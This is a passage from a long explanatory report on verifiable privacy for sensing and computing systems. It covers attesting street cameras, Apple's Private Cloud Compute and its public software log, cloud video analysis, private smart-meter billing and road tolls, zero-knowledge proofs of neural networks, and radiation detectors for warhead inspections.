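| VERSA, by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues | 16-bit MSP430 processor on an FPGA, with motion and temperature programs among the tests | 255 lookup tables (14% more than the plain processor) and 50 registers; a check of 100–200 milliseconds before each run |
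| SensorGuard-RV, by Noori and Shepherd | RISC-V processor on an FPGA, with an accelerometer | 3,155 lookup tables and 2,215 registers; estimated power up from 118 to 368 milliwatts |
| VECODI, by Kiri and colleagues | Arm Cortex-M33 development board, with a camera in one test | 0.83 milliseconds on a run of 1.16 seconds, plus about 230 milliseconds to sign the result |

Only VECODI's tests involved pictures, and each picture took about 1.4 seconds in the camera test. That might be fast enough to count people waiting at a crossing, but not to follow traffic.

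The other two designs would need considerable work before they could protect a camera. The processors VERSA targets can address about 64 kilobytes of memory, but a single uncompressed 640 × 480 greyscale picture takes up about 300 kilobytes. SensorGuard-RV takes 51.9 microseconds to deliver a four-byte reading, so the same picture would take about four seconds to arrive. Most of this delay comes from the accelerometer's slow connection and very little from the encryption, so a version built for cameras could be much faster.

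### Cameras that sign their footage

Some cameras use similar cryptography to prove that a video is genuine. *ProvCam* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) presents a camera module that signs a hash of each video as it records, so that a court or a newsroom can distinguish the footage from an AI-generated fake. The prototype, which also ran on an FPGA, recorded 60 frames a second at 1280 × 720 and used less than 1 watt of extra power.

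The signature shows which camera recorded the video and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show who has watched the video or why, and Liu and colleagues exclude confidentiality from the scope of their design. If San Diego's streetlights had signed their footage, detectives could have collected it just as easily, and it would have made better evidence. Signed footage may therefore be more tempting to reuse.

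ProvCam treats the operator more realistically than the Klagenfurt design does. Liu and colleagues assume that the camera's owner is the attacker and can tap the wires between its chips, so they propose putting the sensor, the image processing and the signing key in one sealed package, with no exposed connections between them. A counting camera could use the same packaging to keep the video inside and release only the counts. Opening the package would still defeat this protection, but that takes much more skill than attaching a wire.

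ProvCam is also vulnerable to the back-room monitor attack. If someone films a fake video playing on a screen, the module will sign the recording. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a depth sensor, which could tell a flat screen from a street. A depth sensor would also strengthen the second phase of the barcode protocol.

### Gaps that a valid signature leaves open

Each signature in these designs describes only one device, so the operator could mount an ordinary camera beside the attested one, or inside the same housing, and the tablet would display the same reassuring result. PAISA explicitly excludes home-made devices and those whose makers do not comply. People can search for hidden cameras with special scanners or by monitoring wireless traffic, but Jakkamsetti and colleagues describe both methods as cumbersome and prone to error. A camera that sends its pictures through a cable also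 produces no wireless traffic. Somebody therefore has to open the housing and look to rule out a second camera.

*Settings.* The Klagenfurt prototype measured the vision programs but not their settings, which Winkler and Rinner left for future work. If a program encrypts regions that move more than a set threshold, an operator could raise the threshold until the camera streamed clear pictures of everyone walking past, while the tablet still reported that the camera encrypts moving regions. Measuring the settings would reveal the change but give the reviewer more to assess. Ten on/off settings allow 1,024 combinations, some of which may make a harmless program intrusive.

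Any update to the file system, even a routine security fix, produces a new measurement that the reviewer has to approve. If the reviewer is slow, the operator must either leave a known flaw unrepaired or run software that fails the pedestrian's check. If the reviewer keeps accepting old versions, the operator can reinstall one with a flaw and exploit it.

The operator can also restart the camera with different software after the pedestrian has left, because the TPM's registers reset at every start. The 2011 design includes regular signed status messages that reveal unscheduled restarts, but they go to the control room. If the operator had to publish these messages, residents could at least see when a camera had restarted or stopped sending them.

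VERSA can encrypt a program's results so that only the controller can read them, and VECODI can prove that a count came from the approved network, but neither restricts what the recipient does with the output. In the Klagenfurt design, the control room can also decrypt the moving regions for an investigation unrelated to the camera's purpose. Winkler and Rinner acknowledged that their system lets people check what a camera does but gives them no influence over it. A pedestrian who objects to what the tablet shows can avoid the street or complain to the operator, and a complaint has more force if a law or contract forbids what the camera is doing.

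## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and its public software log

The attesting cameras from Klagenfurt and elsewhere are research prototypes, but iPhones and Macs already rely on attestation in ordinary use. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to run AI tasks too demanding for the device. Before a phone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation of the software it is running. If that software does not match an entry in a public log, the phone does not send the request.

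A server has to read an email in order to summarise it, so encryption alone cannot protect the text from whoever controls the server. Apple promises to use the text only to answer the request, and designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC) so that outsiders can check this promise.

### Apple's five requirements

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's first description of the design, sets out five requirements:

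- **Stateless computation.** The server uses personal data only to fulfil the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs.
- **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical means enforce the privacy promises, which must not depend on outside components such as load balancers.
- **No privileged runtime access.** Apple's own engineers cannot bypass the protections, even to repair an outage.
- **Non-targetability.** An attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system.
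- **Verifiable transparency.** Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run the same version.

The first requirement is a purpose limit much narrower than San Diego's promise to "enhance public safety". To enforce it, Apple left out remote log-ins and general-purpose logging, so only pre-specified records can leave a server. Each server also encrypts its data volume with a random key that it replaces at every restart, so anything left on the volume becomes unreadable.

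### One request, step by step

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices to see how requests travel. Proofreading a text happens on the device, for example, but summarising an email needs PCC. The request goes through these steps:

1. **Obtain anonymous tokens.** Apple confirms that the device may use the service and signs its tokens "blindly", without seeing them. It therefore cannot recognise them when the device spends them.
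2. **Hide the address.** The phone connects through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, and Apple's servers never see the address.
3. **Find servers.** A load balancer offers a small set of available servers. It doesn't know who is asking, so it cannot steer a particular person to a compromised one.
4. **Check the attestation.** The phone verifies each server's certificate and signed measurement, and looks for that measurement in the public log.
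5. **Encrypt.** The phone encrypts the email so that only the servers that passed the check can decrypt it.
6. **Answer and delete.** A server decrypts the email, returns the summary and deletes both.

The fifth step enforces the check, because a server running any other software cannot read the email. But Apple also writes the phone software that performs the check, so users depend on researchers like Dittmar and colleagues to confirm that it really runs.

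### How a transparency log works

Without a log, Apple could give one phone a different list of acceptable measurements from the others. A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which anyone can detect a later change or deletion, so every phone and researcher can consult the same list.

Such logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. With four software measurements *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the log's operator publishes a single root hash:

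root = H(H(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ H(*c* ‖ *d*))

To prove that *b* is in the log, a server supplies *a* and H(*c* ‖ *d*), and the phone recomputes the root. The proof stays short as the log grows, with only ten hashes required for 1,024 entries. Altering an old entry changes the root, and a similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's. The operator could still show one log to a target and another to everyone else, so people in different places have to compare the roots they receive.

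Apple can still approve a harmful release, but phones will not accept it until Apple lists its measurement in the public log. Apple then has up to 90 days to publish the software itself, so the release could run for nearly three months before outsiders could examine it. Apple could not later remove the measurement from the log without detection.

### What researchers receive and what they have found

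Apple publishes the compiled software of every production release. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a test environment that runs this software on an ordinary Mac. Apple also publishes source code for some components, including the one that filters the logs leaving a server. It offers up to $1 million for remotely running arbitrary code on a server and up to $250,000 for remotely obtaining a user's request.

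In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits warned that Apple's entirely custom technology would make outside audits much harder. Dittmar and colleagues encountered this difficulty two years later. Private Cloud Compute has no reproducible builds, so nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published files match the source code.

The team's main findings were that iPhones and Macs follow the PCC protocol and that replies showed no sign of depending on a user's earlier requests. But the servers handled tokens less strictly than Apple's documents describe. The team could use a "one-time" token two to five times, and could use tokens from a different Mac. Servers also accepted a second, longer-lived token after the team overwrote its signature with zeros, although Apple's published source code checks that signature.

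These lapses mostly affect who can use the service and do not expose anyone's email. But the missing signature check matters for purpose limits, because the published code contained a safeguard that was apparently switched off on the servers. A resident who read the source code of a people counter could be misled in the same way.

Other researchers have found more serious flaws. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reported that Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of a security company, earned a $150,000 bounty for exploiting a faulty check during a server's start-up and diverting data about the AI requests it was processing. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes a bug that Apple has fixed and that may be the same one. A measurement identifies a software release but doesn't show whether it has bugs,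 so phones could not have distinguished the flawed release from a sound one.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested whether an approved program could secretly keep information from the data it processes. They focused on Apple Reference Image, a feature that sends raw photographs to PCC to certify that a genuine iPhone took them. They built two programs in a small model of the system. Both processed 27 photographs, passed the same attestation and log checks, and returned identical files, but one also kept a gradient, the list of adjustments that training would make to a neural network.

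A gradient can reveal the whole picture it was computed from. If the network's first layer computes W*x* + *b* from a picture *x*, the gradient for row *i* of W is δᵢ*x* and the gradient for *b*ᵢ is δᵢ. Dividing the first by the second gives *x*. Husain and Nguyen recovered a 64 × 64 input almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of gradient.

The experiment didn't use Apple's servers and isn't evidence that Apple trains on these photographs. Husain and Nguyen approved both programs themselves, whereas Apple would have to log the second program's measurement and publish its compiled file. The phone's check would still pass, so someone would have to catch the program by reading its compiled code and noticing what it kept. Husain and Nguyen recommend restricting what a server can store or send out, which is easier to verify than the intentions behind a program.

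### PCC in late 2026

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, wherever it runs. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

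The full set of protections was to arrive gradually during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple's own servers would keep running alongside Google's. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026), Apple now asks users for consent before sending their data to Google Cloud. Dittmar and colleagues had found that earlier software didn't tell users when a task left the device and had no setting to prevent it.

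The range of tasks has also grown. On 7 July, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a longer table of contents in Apple's security guide. It lists analysis of home security camera recordings and an agent for longer conversations that keeps "bounded cross-request state". Keeping state between requests seems hard to reconcile with the promise of stateless computation, though the state may last only as long as the connection. Researchers can examine the published software to judge this.

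PCC's protections cover only data sent to PCC. In *「プライバシーとセキュリティ」グループラボ* (2026), a question session for app developers, Apple's engineers explained that these protections do not apply when an app sends data to another company's model.

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 (Yagnik, 2025). Google said in its technical brief that an outside auditor had validated the design and that mechanisms for deeper independent verification would follow. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), spent 21 person-days on the architecture and another 64 on selected components.

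Google also plans to give the service a memory that follows users across devices, according to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026). Attestation is compatible with either policy because it can identify a program that stores everything as reliably as one that deletes everything.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features on messages, uses a log kept by a third party. sysdesign-wiki, a reference site for software engineers, quotes WhatsApp's owner, Meta, as saying that the app checks a server's measurements against this log before connecting. Having a third party keep the log makes it harder for Meta to show different users different versions of it.

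### Visor and video analysis in the cloud

PCC's method can also protect video. *Visor* (Poddar, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that analyses camera footage in a cloud data centre without revealing it to the cloud company. The camera encrypts its video and sends it to a trusted execution environment that spans an ordinary processor and a graphics chip. The processor decodes the video, finds moving objects and crops the image around each one. A neural network on the graphics chip then classifies the objects as, for example, cars or people.

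Encryption and isolation were not enough, because the order in which a program reads its memory can reveal what is in the picture. Poddar and colleagues showed that someone who controlled the rest of the server could reconstruct the shapes and positions of every moving object. This information might reveal when patients visit a clinic or whether a visitor uses a wheelchair.

Visor therefore makes each step "data-oblivious", so that the program performs the same memory operations whatever the picture shows. An ordinary program might update a pixel's record only if the pixel has changed. A data-oblivious program calculates

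new value = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

for every pixel, where *m* is 1 if the pixel has changed and 0 if it has not, *a* is the updated value and *b* is the old one. Visor also sends dummy objects to the graphics chip to hide how many real ones are in the frame, and pads the encrypted video because a busy street produces more data than an empty one.

Data-oblivious processing made Visor two to six times slower. Visor was still up to 1,000 times faster than a simpler data-oblivious design and could analyse several video streams in real time.

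In 2020 Visor had to rely on a research design for the protected graphics chip. Nvidia added trusted execution to its commercial chips in 2023, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which an Intel processor and Nvidia graphics chips attest together and encrypt the links between them. A city could now rent the kind of hardware Visor needed, but encrypting the links does not by itself hide the pattern of memory access. On Google's servers, Apple also attests the surrounding software, so that nobody can run a program there to watch for such patterns.

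Apple's analysis of home camera recordings is the closest deployed counterpart to Visor. Users can search all their stored video in ordinary language and read descriptions of what happened, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence security camera features just seriously undercut Ring and Google*. PCC is meant to hide the video from Apple, but the camera's owner can search it for a neighbour or a cleaner.

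Visor likewise protects the camera's owner from the cloud company. To protect the people being filmed from the owner, the camera would have to encrypt its video so that only an approved program, such as one that counts pedestrians, could decrypt it, and the owner must not have the key.

### A passer-by cannot withhold an image

An iPhone sends the email only after the server has passed the check. A person in the street has no such control, because the camera captures their face before they can check anything, and a failed check afterward does not undo the capture.

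The camera could send video only to servers that pass the check, as the phone does. But the operator controls the camera, so residents would need evidence about the camera too. Attestation by the camera could provide some of this evidence. Residents would also need some power to have a camera removed when the evidence is missing, because the operator may not mind a failed check.

### When the operator holds the machine

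Apple's threat model includes a skilled attacker who can physically reach a server. Apple photographs components in high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks it runs when the server reaches the data centre. The anonymous routing limits the damage if an attacker succeeds, since one compromised server receives only a small share of requests and the attacker cannot choose whose requests those are.

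In 2025 several research teams showed that the hardware protections in widely used server processors can fail against someone with physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD responded that they had not designed their products to withstand such attacks, and that customers should protect the servers physically.

That answer is reasonable for a company renting space in a data centre where guards protect the customer's data from intruders. It is much less helpful when a police force keeps the video server in its own basement, because the guards there work for the police, who could try to extract the signing key and forge attestations.

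Apple's anonymous routing would not help either, because it is designed to stop an attacker who wants one person's requests among many millions and does not know which server will receive them. A police force that wants its own city's video already knows where the video is.

A city could reduce this risk by placing the server with a body that has no interest in the footage, such as a court or a data protection authority. It could also require signatures from chips by two independent makers, as Apple does for some components in Google's data centres, though this adds little if the operator has access to both chips. Chips that outsiders can inspect would help detect hidden features, but someone can still extract the key from such a chip.

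### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A different problem arises when an outside company hosts the server and wants to enforce its own rules. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

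Microsoft said in May that a review of the Israeli military's use of its products had found no evidence of a breach. After the August report, it opened another review with outside lawyers. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The new review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including that the ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had by then moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre.

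Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content. It relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. The journalists had leaked documents and people willing to talk. None of this evidence required access to the recordings, so confidential computing (cloud services built on trusted execution environments) would probably not have prevented the outcome.

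It could, however, make such a case harder to detect. Confidential computing treats the cloud company as a potential attacker. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, for example, assume that the cloud company may try to copy a customer's data from memory, and their design is meant to prevent this. If a customer buys Microsoft's speech-to-text service, Microsoft can tell that someone is transcribing a large amount of speech. If the same customer runs its own transcription model in a trusted execution environment, Microsoft sees only how much storage and processing time the customer uses, and could have trouble telling an archive of intercepted calls from a film studio's backups.

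The customer has good reasons to want this secrecy. A hospital or a human rights group needs protection from a prying cloud company as much as an intelligence agency does. The hardware cannot detect which kind of customer is using it, so a general power for the supplier to look inside would weaken the protection for all of them.

A supplier could instead make attestation a condition of service, requiring the customer to show, without revealing its data, that it was running a program from an approved list. Bing and colleagues go further and let an auditor check that a customer's operations followed an agreed policy, using a zero-knowledge proof that reveals neither the data nor the customer's code. Their prototype added less than 5% to the running time when fine-tuning a language model and less than 17% when analysing data.

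A suitable policy would be difficult to write, because a transcription program runs the same way on one suspect's calls, recorded under a warrant, as on a whole population's. A program can't enforce a rule as vague as "no mass surveillance", but it could require a judge's digital signature for each phone number, as it could for plate searches. Microsoft would then have to decide which countries' judges to accept.

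## Cryptographic proofs, from electricity bills to neural networks

Zero-knowledge proofs let a verifier check a calculation without trusting the machine that did it. Around 2010, researchers found a practical use for them in electricity meters, which are much simpler sensors than cameras.

### What a smart meter reveals

Smart meters typically record consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, which lets suppliers charge more at peak hours. The readings also show when people wake up, cook and go out. *Britain's smart meter programme* (Brown, 2014) lists what such data might reveal, including whether a parent has left a child home alone and how often someone comes home when the bars close. The upper house of the Dutch parliament rejected two smart meter bills in 2009 over privacy.

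To bill a customer, the supplier needs only one number per billing period. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) describes a system that gives the supplier this number and a way to check it. The meter signs its readings and passes them to the household, whose phone or web browser calculates the bill. The household can use any software it likes, because a wrong bill will fail the supplier's check.

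### Checking a bill of 230 cents

Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum (2011), in *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing*, describe a version that runs on a small box, such as a home router, between the meter and the supplier. It uses Pedersen commitments. To commit to a reading *x*, the meter picks a random number *r* and computes

C = g^x · h^r mod p,

where p is a large prime and g and h are fixed public numbers. The commitment hides the reading because any other reading, combined with a suitable *r*, would give the same C.

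Suppose a household uses 2, 5 and 3 kWh in three periods, at prices of 10, 30 and 20 cents per kWh.

1. **Commit.** The meter picks random numbers r₁, r₂ and r₃ and computes C₁ = g^2 · h^r₁, C₂ = g^5 · h^r₂ and C₃ = g^3 · h^r₃. It signs the commitments and gives the readings and random numbers only to the household.
2. **Calculate.** The household's device works out the bill, 2 × 10 + 5 × 30 + 3 × 20 = 230 cents. It also computes R = 10r₁ + 30r₂ + 20r₃, and sends the supplier 230, R and the signed commitments.
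3. **Combine.** The supplier raises each commitment to the power of its public price and multiplies the results: C₁^10 · C₂^30 · C₃^20 = g^(20 + 150 + 60) · h^R = g^230 · h^R.
4. **Compare.** The supplier computes g^230 · h^R directly from the two numbers it received. If the results match, the bill is correct.

The supplier never sees the readings. Readings of 5, 4 and 3 kWh would also have cost 230 cents, so the supplier can't tell from the total which set is real. With only three readings, few sets fit the total, but a month of half-hourly metering produces about 1,440 readings, so the supplier can learn very little from the total about any single evening.

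To falsely claim a bill of 200 cents, the household would need another number R′ for which g^200 · h^R′ = g^230 · h^R. This requires finding a power of h that equals g^30, which is infeasible for a large p as long as nobody knows how g and h are related. The household also cannot leave out an expensive reading, because the meter in Rial and Danezis's scheme numbers its readings.

This check works when prices depend only on the time of day. If the price also rises with consumption, disclosing which price applied would reveal something about the reading, so the household needs a full zero-knowledge proof. In Rial and Danezis' tests, a browser took 190 milliseconds to prepare a simple bill for a week's 336 readings, and a server checked it in 107 milliseconds. For 1,000 readings, the data sent with the bill took up about 250 kilobytes under the simple tariff and over 10 megabytes under a complex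 one. The meter has little extra to do or send. Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), a guide for manufacturers, puts the additional traffic at 2.2% if the meter signs its readings once a month.

The supplier still has to trust the meter to measure correctly, and the household has to trust it not to send the readings to the supplier by another route. A supplier that provides the meter could also secretly set the starting value of the meter's random number generator. The supplier would then know each *r* and could try every plausible reading until one matched the commitment. Rial and Danezis offer a slower variant in which the household chooses the random numbers for the commitments.

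### Road tolls and random checks

Similar cryptography can calculate a road toll without giving the toll company a record of the driver's route. Balasch, Rial and colleagues built such a system in *PrETP*. A unit in the car divides each journey into segments, which were one kilometre long in the prototype. It sends the company the total toll, with commitments to the place, time and price of each segment.

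In *VPriv*, by Popa, Balakrishnan and Blumberg, each car instead uploads its positions under random labels, so the company receives everyone's positions mixed together. The driver's computer then proves that the total is correct by answering several rounds of questions. Each round has at least a one-in-two chance of exposing a false total, so ten rounds expose at least 99.9% of them.

Neither calculation can detect that a driver has unplugged the unit, since the proof will be valid for whatever positions were recorded. Both systems therefore rely on random checks. A roadside plate reader or a police car records a passing car, and the driver has to produce matching data or face a penalty. In PrETP, the unit does this by opening the commitment for that place and time.

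If the chance of a check in any minute is *p*, the chance of at least one check in *m* minutes is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

When *p* is one in ten, a cheating driver has a 95% chance of meeting a check within 29 minutes. When *p* is one in 500, reaching the same chance takes about 25 hours of driving. Popa and colleagues also replayed a year of journeys by 27 limousines, mostly around Boston, and found that 20 well-placed police cars would have seen about 90% of the vehicles' daily routes.

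The checks bring back plate readers, which may photograph many honest drivers to catch a few cheats. The toll company learns a handful of sightings instead of every route, but only a rule like Germany's toll law would stop police from asking for those sightings.

### Why suppliers kept collecting readings

No energy supplier appears to have adopted the billing protocol. *Lessons Learned from Implementing Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Smart Meters* (Defend, 2015) describes the closest thing to a deployment, a trial by the manufacturer Elster and the Dutch grid operator Alliander on four meters and later 100. The meters ran a simpler protocol that adds up consumption across many homes and hides each home's share. The team had also written a billing program, but chose the simpler protocol because it was easier to fit into existing equipment.

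Britain considered such methods but did not require them. According to Brown, the energy ministry thought the field too immature. People involved in the programme told Brown that suppliers had ridiculed the idea as too far from their existing processes, and that the industry wanted the personal data. One large supplier estimated that better forecasts from half-hourly readings could save £1 billion a year. The ministry settled on consent rules that let suppliers take monthly readings without asking, daily readings unless the customer objected, and half-hourly readings if the customer agreed.

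*A Collusion-Resistance Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering Protocol for Operational Utility* (2025) still lists complexity, expense and difficulty of scaling as problems for private metering in general. But with Rial and Danezis' billing calculation, a single processor core in 2010 could have checked three weeks of bills for all 27 million British households in about 12 days. The suppliers' interest in the readings seems a better explanation than cost. McNally's *Privacy improvements could enable smart meters to unlock lower energy bills* reports that Imperial College London's Energy Futures Lab has recommended combining several privacy techniques so that companies can still use detailed data.

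The toll systems seem to have remained prototypes as well. PrETP's unit cost $500 to build, though its designers expected mass production to reduce this greatly. With its shortest cryptographic keys, the unit could keep up with a car travelling at 350 km/h, but with the longest keys it fell behind at speeds above 57 km/h.

### Turning a neural network into equations

An electricity bill is a weighted sum, with prices as the weights. A neural network also consists largely of weighted sums, often with millions of weights, but non-linear steps come between the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The supplier's trick of multiplying commitments cannot handle these steps, so networks need more elaborate proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the usual method.

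1. **Convert to whole numbers.** Networks normally use decimals, while proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a prime. The prover therefore scales and rounds the weights and pixels, so the network it proves is a close approximation of the original.
2. **Write equations.** If a unit in the network multiplies two pixels, 3 and 5, by weights of 2 and −1, the equation is s = 2 × 3 + (−1) × 5 = 1.
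3. **Look up the non-linear steps.** A public table lists all valid pairs of input and output. For the step that removes negative numbers, it includes (1, 1) and (−4, 0). The prover shows that each pair it used is in the table.
4. **Commit.** The prover commits to the weights, the picture and the intermediate values, such as *s*.
5. **Prove.** The prover shows that the committed values satisfy every equation, without revealing them.

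Checking each multiplication separately would take the verifier as long as running the network. Many systems avoid this with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the prover claims that a function f(x₁, …, xₙ) adds up to S over all 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones. The prover first sends a short polynomial q(X), which should be the sum over the remaining variables with X in place of x₁. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = S, picks a random number t and asks the prover to show that q(t) is the right sum when x₁ = t. Each round removes one variable and halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. At the end, the verifier checks f at a single random point.

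If S is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Two different short polynomials agree at only a few values, so a random *t* almost certainly exposes the false one in a later round. In practice, a hash function can supply the random numbers, so a camera's operator could publish a proof for anyone to check later.

### The cost of a proof

Proving a network's output takes far longer than computing it. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but some proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, which can take up much more memory than the network. Xia and colleagues cite a proof of one training step of a 7-billion-parameter language model. Generating the proof allocated 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and it fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handled one layer at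 a time.

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) greatly widened the range of vision models that a single system can prove. It handles every model in MLPerf's Edge suite, a standard set of AI speed tests. These include ResNet-50, which classifies pictures and has about 25 million weights, and RetinaNet, which finds objects in a picture, as a people counter must. The proofs ran on a server with 64 processor threads and 4 terabytes of memory. ZKTorch was up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system, and its proofs were at least three times smaller than those of specialised systems such as zkCNN.

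Language models show current proving speeds more clearly. Chen and colleagues wrote that proving one run of a 7-billion-parameter model could take hundreds of hours with general-purpose methods. The newer systems zkLLM, zkGPT, DeepProve and Attestable are much faster, according to figures that Xia and colleagues collected. The last column of the table below shows how many pictures a camera would take in the same time at 30 frames a second. A token is a word or part of a word.

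| System | What it proved | Proving time | Hardware | Camera frames in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | One Nvidia A100 | About 24,000 |
| zkGPT | One run of GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds | Server without a graphics chip | About 650 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (124 million parameters), per token | 0.34–0.47 seconds | Server without a graphics chip | 10–14 |
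| Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), per token | 0.019 seconds | One Nvidia H100 | Less than 1 |

The settings differ too much for an exact ranking, but the range is wide. zkGPT's run probably covered 32 tokens, which would take a few billion multiplications, about as many as ResNet-50 needs for one picture. If a picture took as long to prove as that run, a server could prove only one frame in about 650.

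Attestable's speed suggests that much faster proofs for image networks may be possible. It proves 53 tokens a second, and each token requires more arithmetic than running ResNet-50 on one picture. However, image networks produce many intermediate values for each multiplication, so the same method might be slower for them. A camera has the advantage of running the same network on every frame. Xia and colleagues see reusing commitments to fixed weights as a promising way to reduce the computation needed for proofs.

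Proof size matters as well as speed. zkLLM's proof is less than 200 kilobytes, and Attestable's is between 4.4 and 7.9 megabytes. Even at 200 kilobytes per frame, a camera that proved 30 frames a second would send 6 megabytes of proofs every second, more than a typical compressed video stream. ZKTorch can fold many small proofs into one, so a city that publishes one count a minute might need only one combined proof a minute.

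A street camera has neither the space nor the power for an H100, which is a data-centre chip. The camera would have to send its video elsewhere for proving, and someone could copy it there. The signed statements of Kiri and colleagues avoid this because the picture never has to leave the device, but the verifier has to trust the processor.

Random checks like those in the toll systems would reduce the number of proofs required. The camera could commit to every frame and its result, and an auditor could later pick a random sample of frames whose results the operator must prove. If the operator had used the wrong network on one frame in 100, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such frame, but it would probably miss a single forbidden search. The operator would also have to keep the frames until the auditor had chosen, which conflicts with a promise to delete them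 immediately.

### Whether the picture is real

A valid proof shows only that the committed network, run on the committed picture, produces the stated output. The sensor would have to sign the picture to show that it is genuine, as a smart meter signs its readings. Random checks like those on drivers would be hard to use here, because a second camera at the crossing would film the same people again.

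The operator could also leave frames out. If the sensor numbered each frame, as the smart meter numbers its readings, any gap would be visible. The law could then require the operator to publish each minute's commitments on time and explain missing numbers, since a proof can't force the operator to produce the next proof.

Some proofs still require a little trust. ZKTorch relies on public parameters that a group generates together, using a secret that no one must learn. If all the participants colluded, they could recover the secret and forge proofs. One honest participant is enough to prevent this, so a city or a privacy group could protect itself by taking part.

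### Whether the network suits its purpose

The commitment fixes which network ran, but does not guarantee that the network counts accurately or that its counts contain no hidden information. Better sensors do not help, because a bad network can miscount or hide information just as easily when the picture is genuine.

Someone has to test the network, and a law or contract can require the operator to allow it. Chen and colleagues point out that a proof can show that a model passed an audit while keeping its weights secret. For example, an auditor could choose 10,000 street scenes and receive a proof of how many people the committed network counted in each. This would be good evidence of accuracy on those scenes, but the network could still behave differently when a particular face appears. Publishing the weights would let outsiders look for such behavior, although they could miss it. If a system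 also uses a match list, a proof can show which committed list it used, but not whether the right entries are on it.

### Why a proof cannot rule out a second program

A server might receive a camera's video, count the people in it and send a valid proof of each count. If its operator installs a second program that copies the video and searches it for faces, the counting program still runs as before, so the server sends exactly the same proofs. A verifier who sees only the proofs cannot distinguish this server from an honest one. This is true of any proof about the counting program alone, however fast or advanced.

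Smart metering largely avoids the problem because the household both holds the readings and produces the proof. The household has no reason to misuse its own readings, and the supplier, which might, never receives them. With a street camera, the operator holds the video and produces the proof, while the people in the video can only check it. Zero knowledge then keeps the operator's secrets from the public but does not stop the operator from misusing the video.

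Hardware that restricts which programs can read the sensor, as in the design by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, can narrow this gap. But the city would then be relying on trusted hardware and physical inspection again.

A law can forbid the second program and give a regulator the power to search the operator's servers. Such searches are more likely to succeed if the operator is not allowed to keep any video, because any stored footage is then evidence of a breach. If the operator is allowed to keep video for another purpose, such as investigating accidents, the inspector has to work out what every program with access to the video has done.

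## Radiation detectors for warhead inspections

A regulator can search a camera operator's servers and look at the stored video, but inspectors who want to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead cannot look inside, because the state that owns the warhead (the host) will not show foreigners how it is built. The inspectors need a sensor that shows whether a warhead is present and reveals nothing else about the contents. The host and the inspectors have good reason to suspect each other of rigging that sensor.

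Treaties between Washington and Moscow focused on missiles and bombers rather than the warheads themselves, and the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet verifiably confirmed the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another. So although researchers have worked on detectors for warhead inspections for more than thirty years, the detectors have been used only in tests, exercises and demonstrations.

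### A spectrum reduced to a light

Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector counts the rays at each energy. The resulting spectrum shows which isotopes are present and gives clues to their mass and arrangement. An information barrier is a set of hardware, software and procedures that compares the spectrum with an agreed criterion and displays only whether the object passes, for example with a green or red light.

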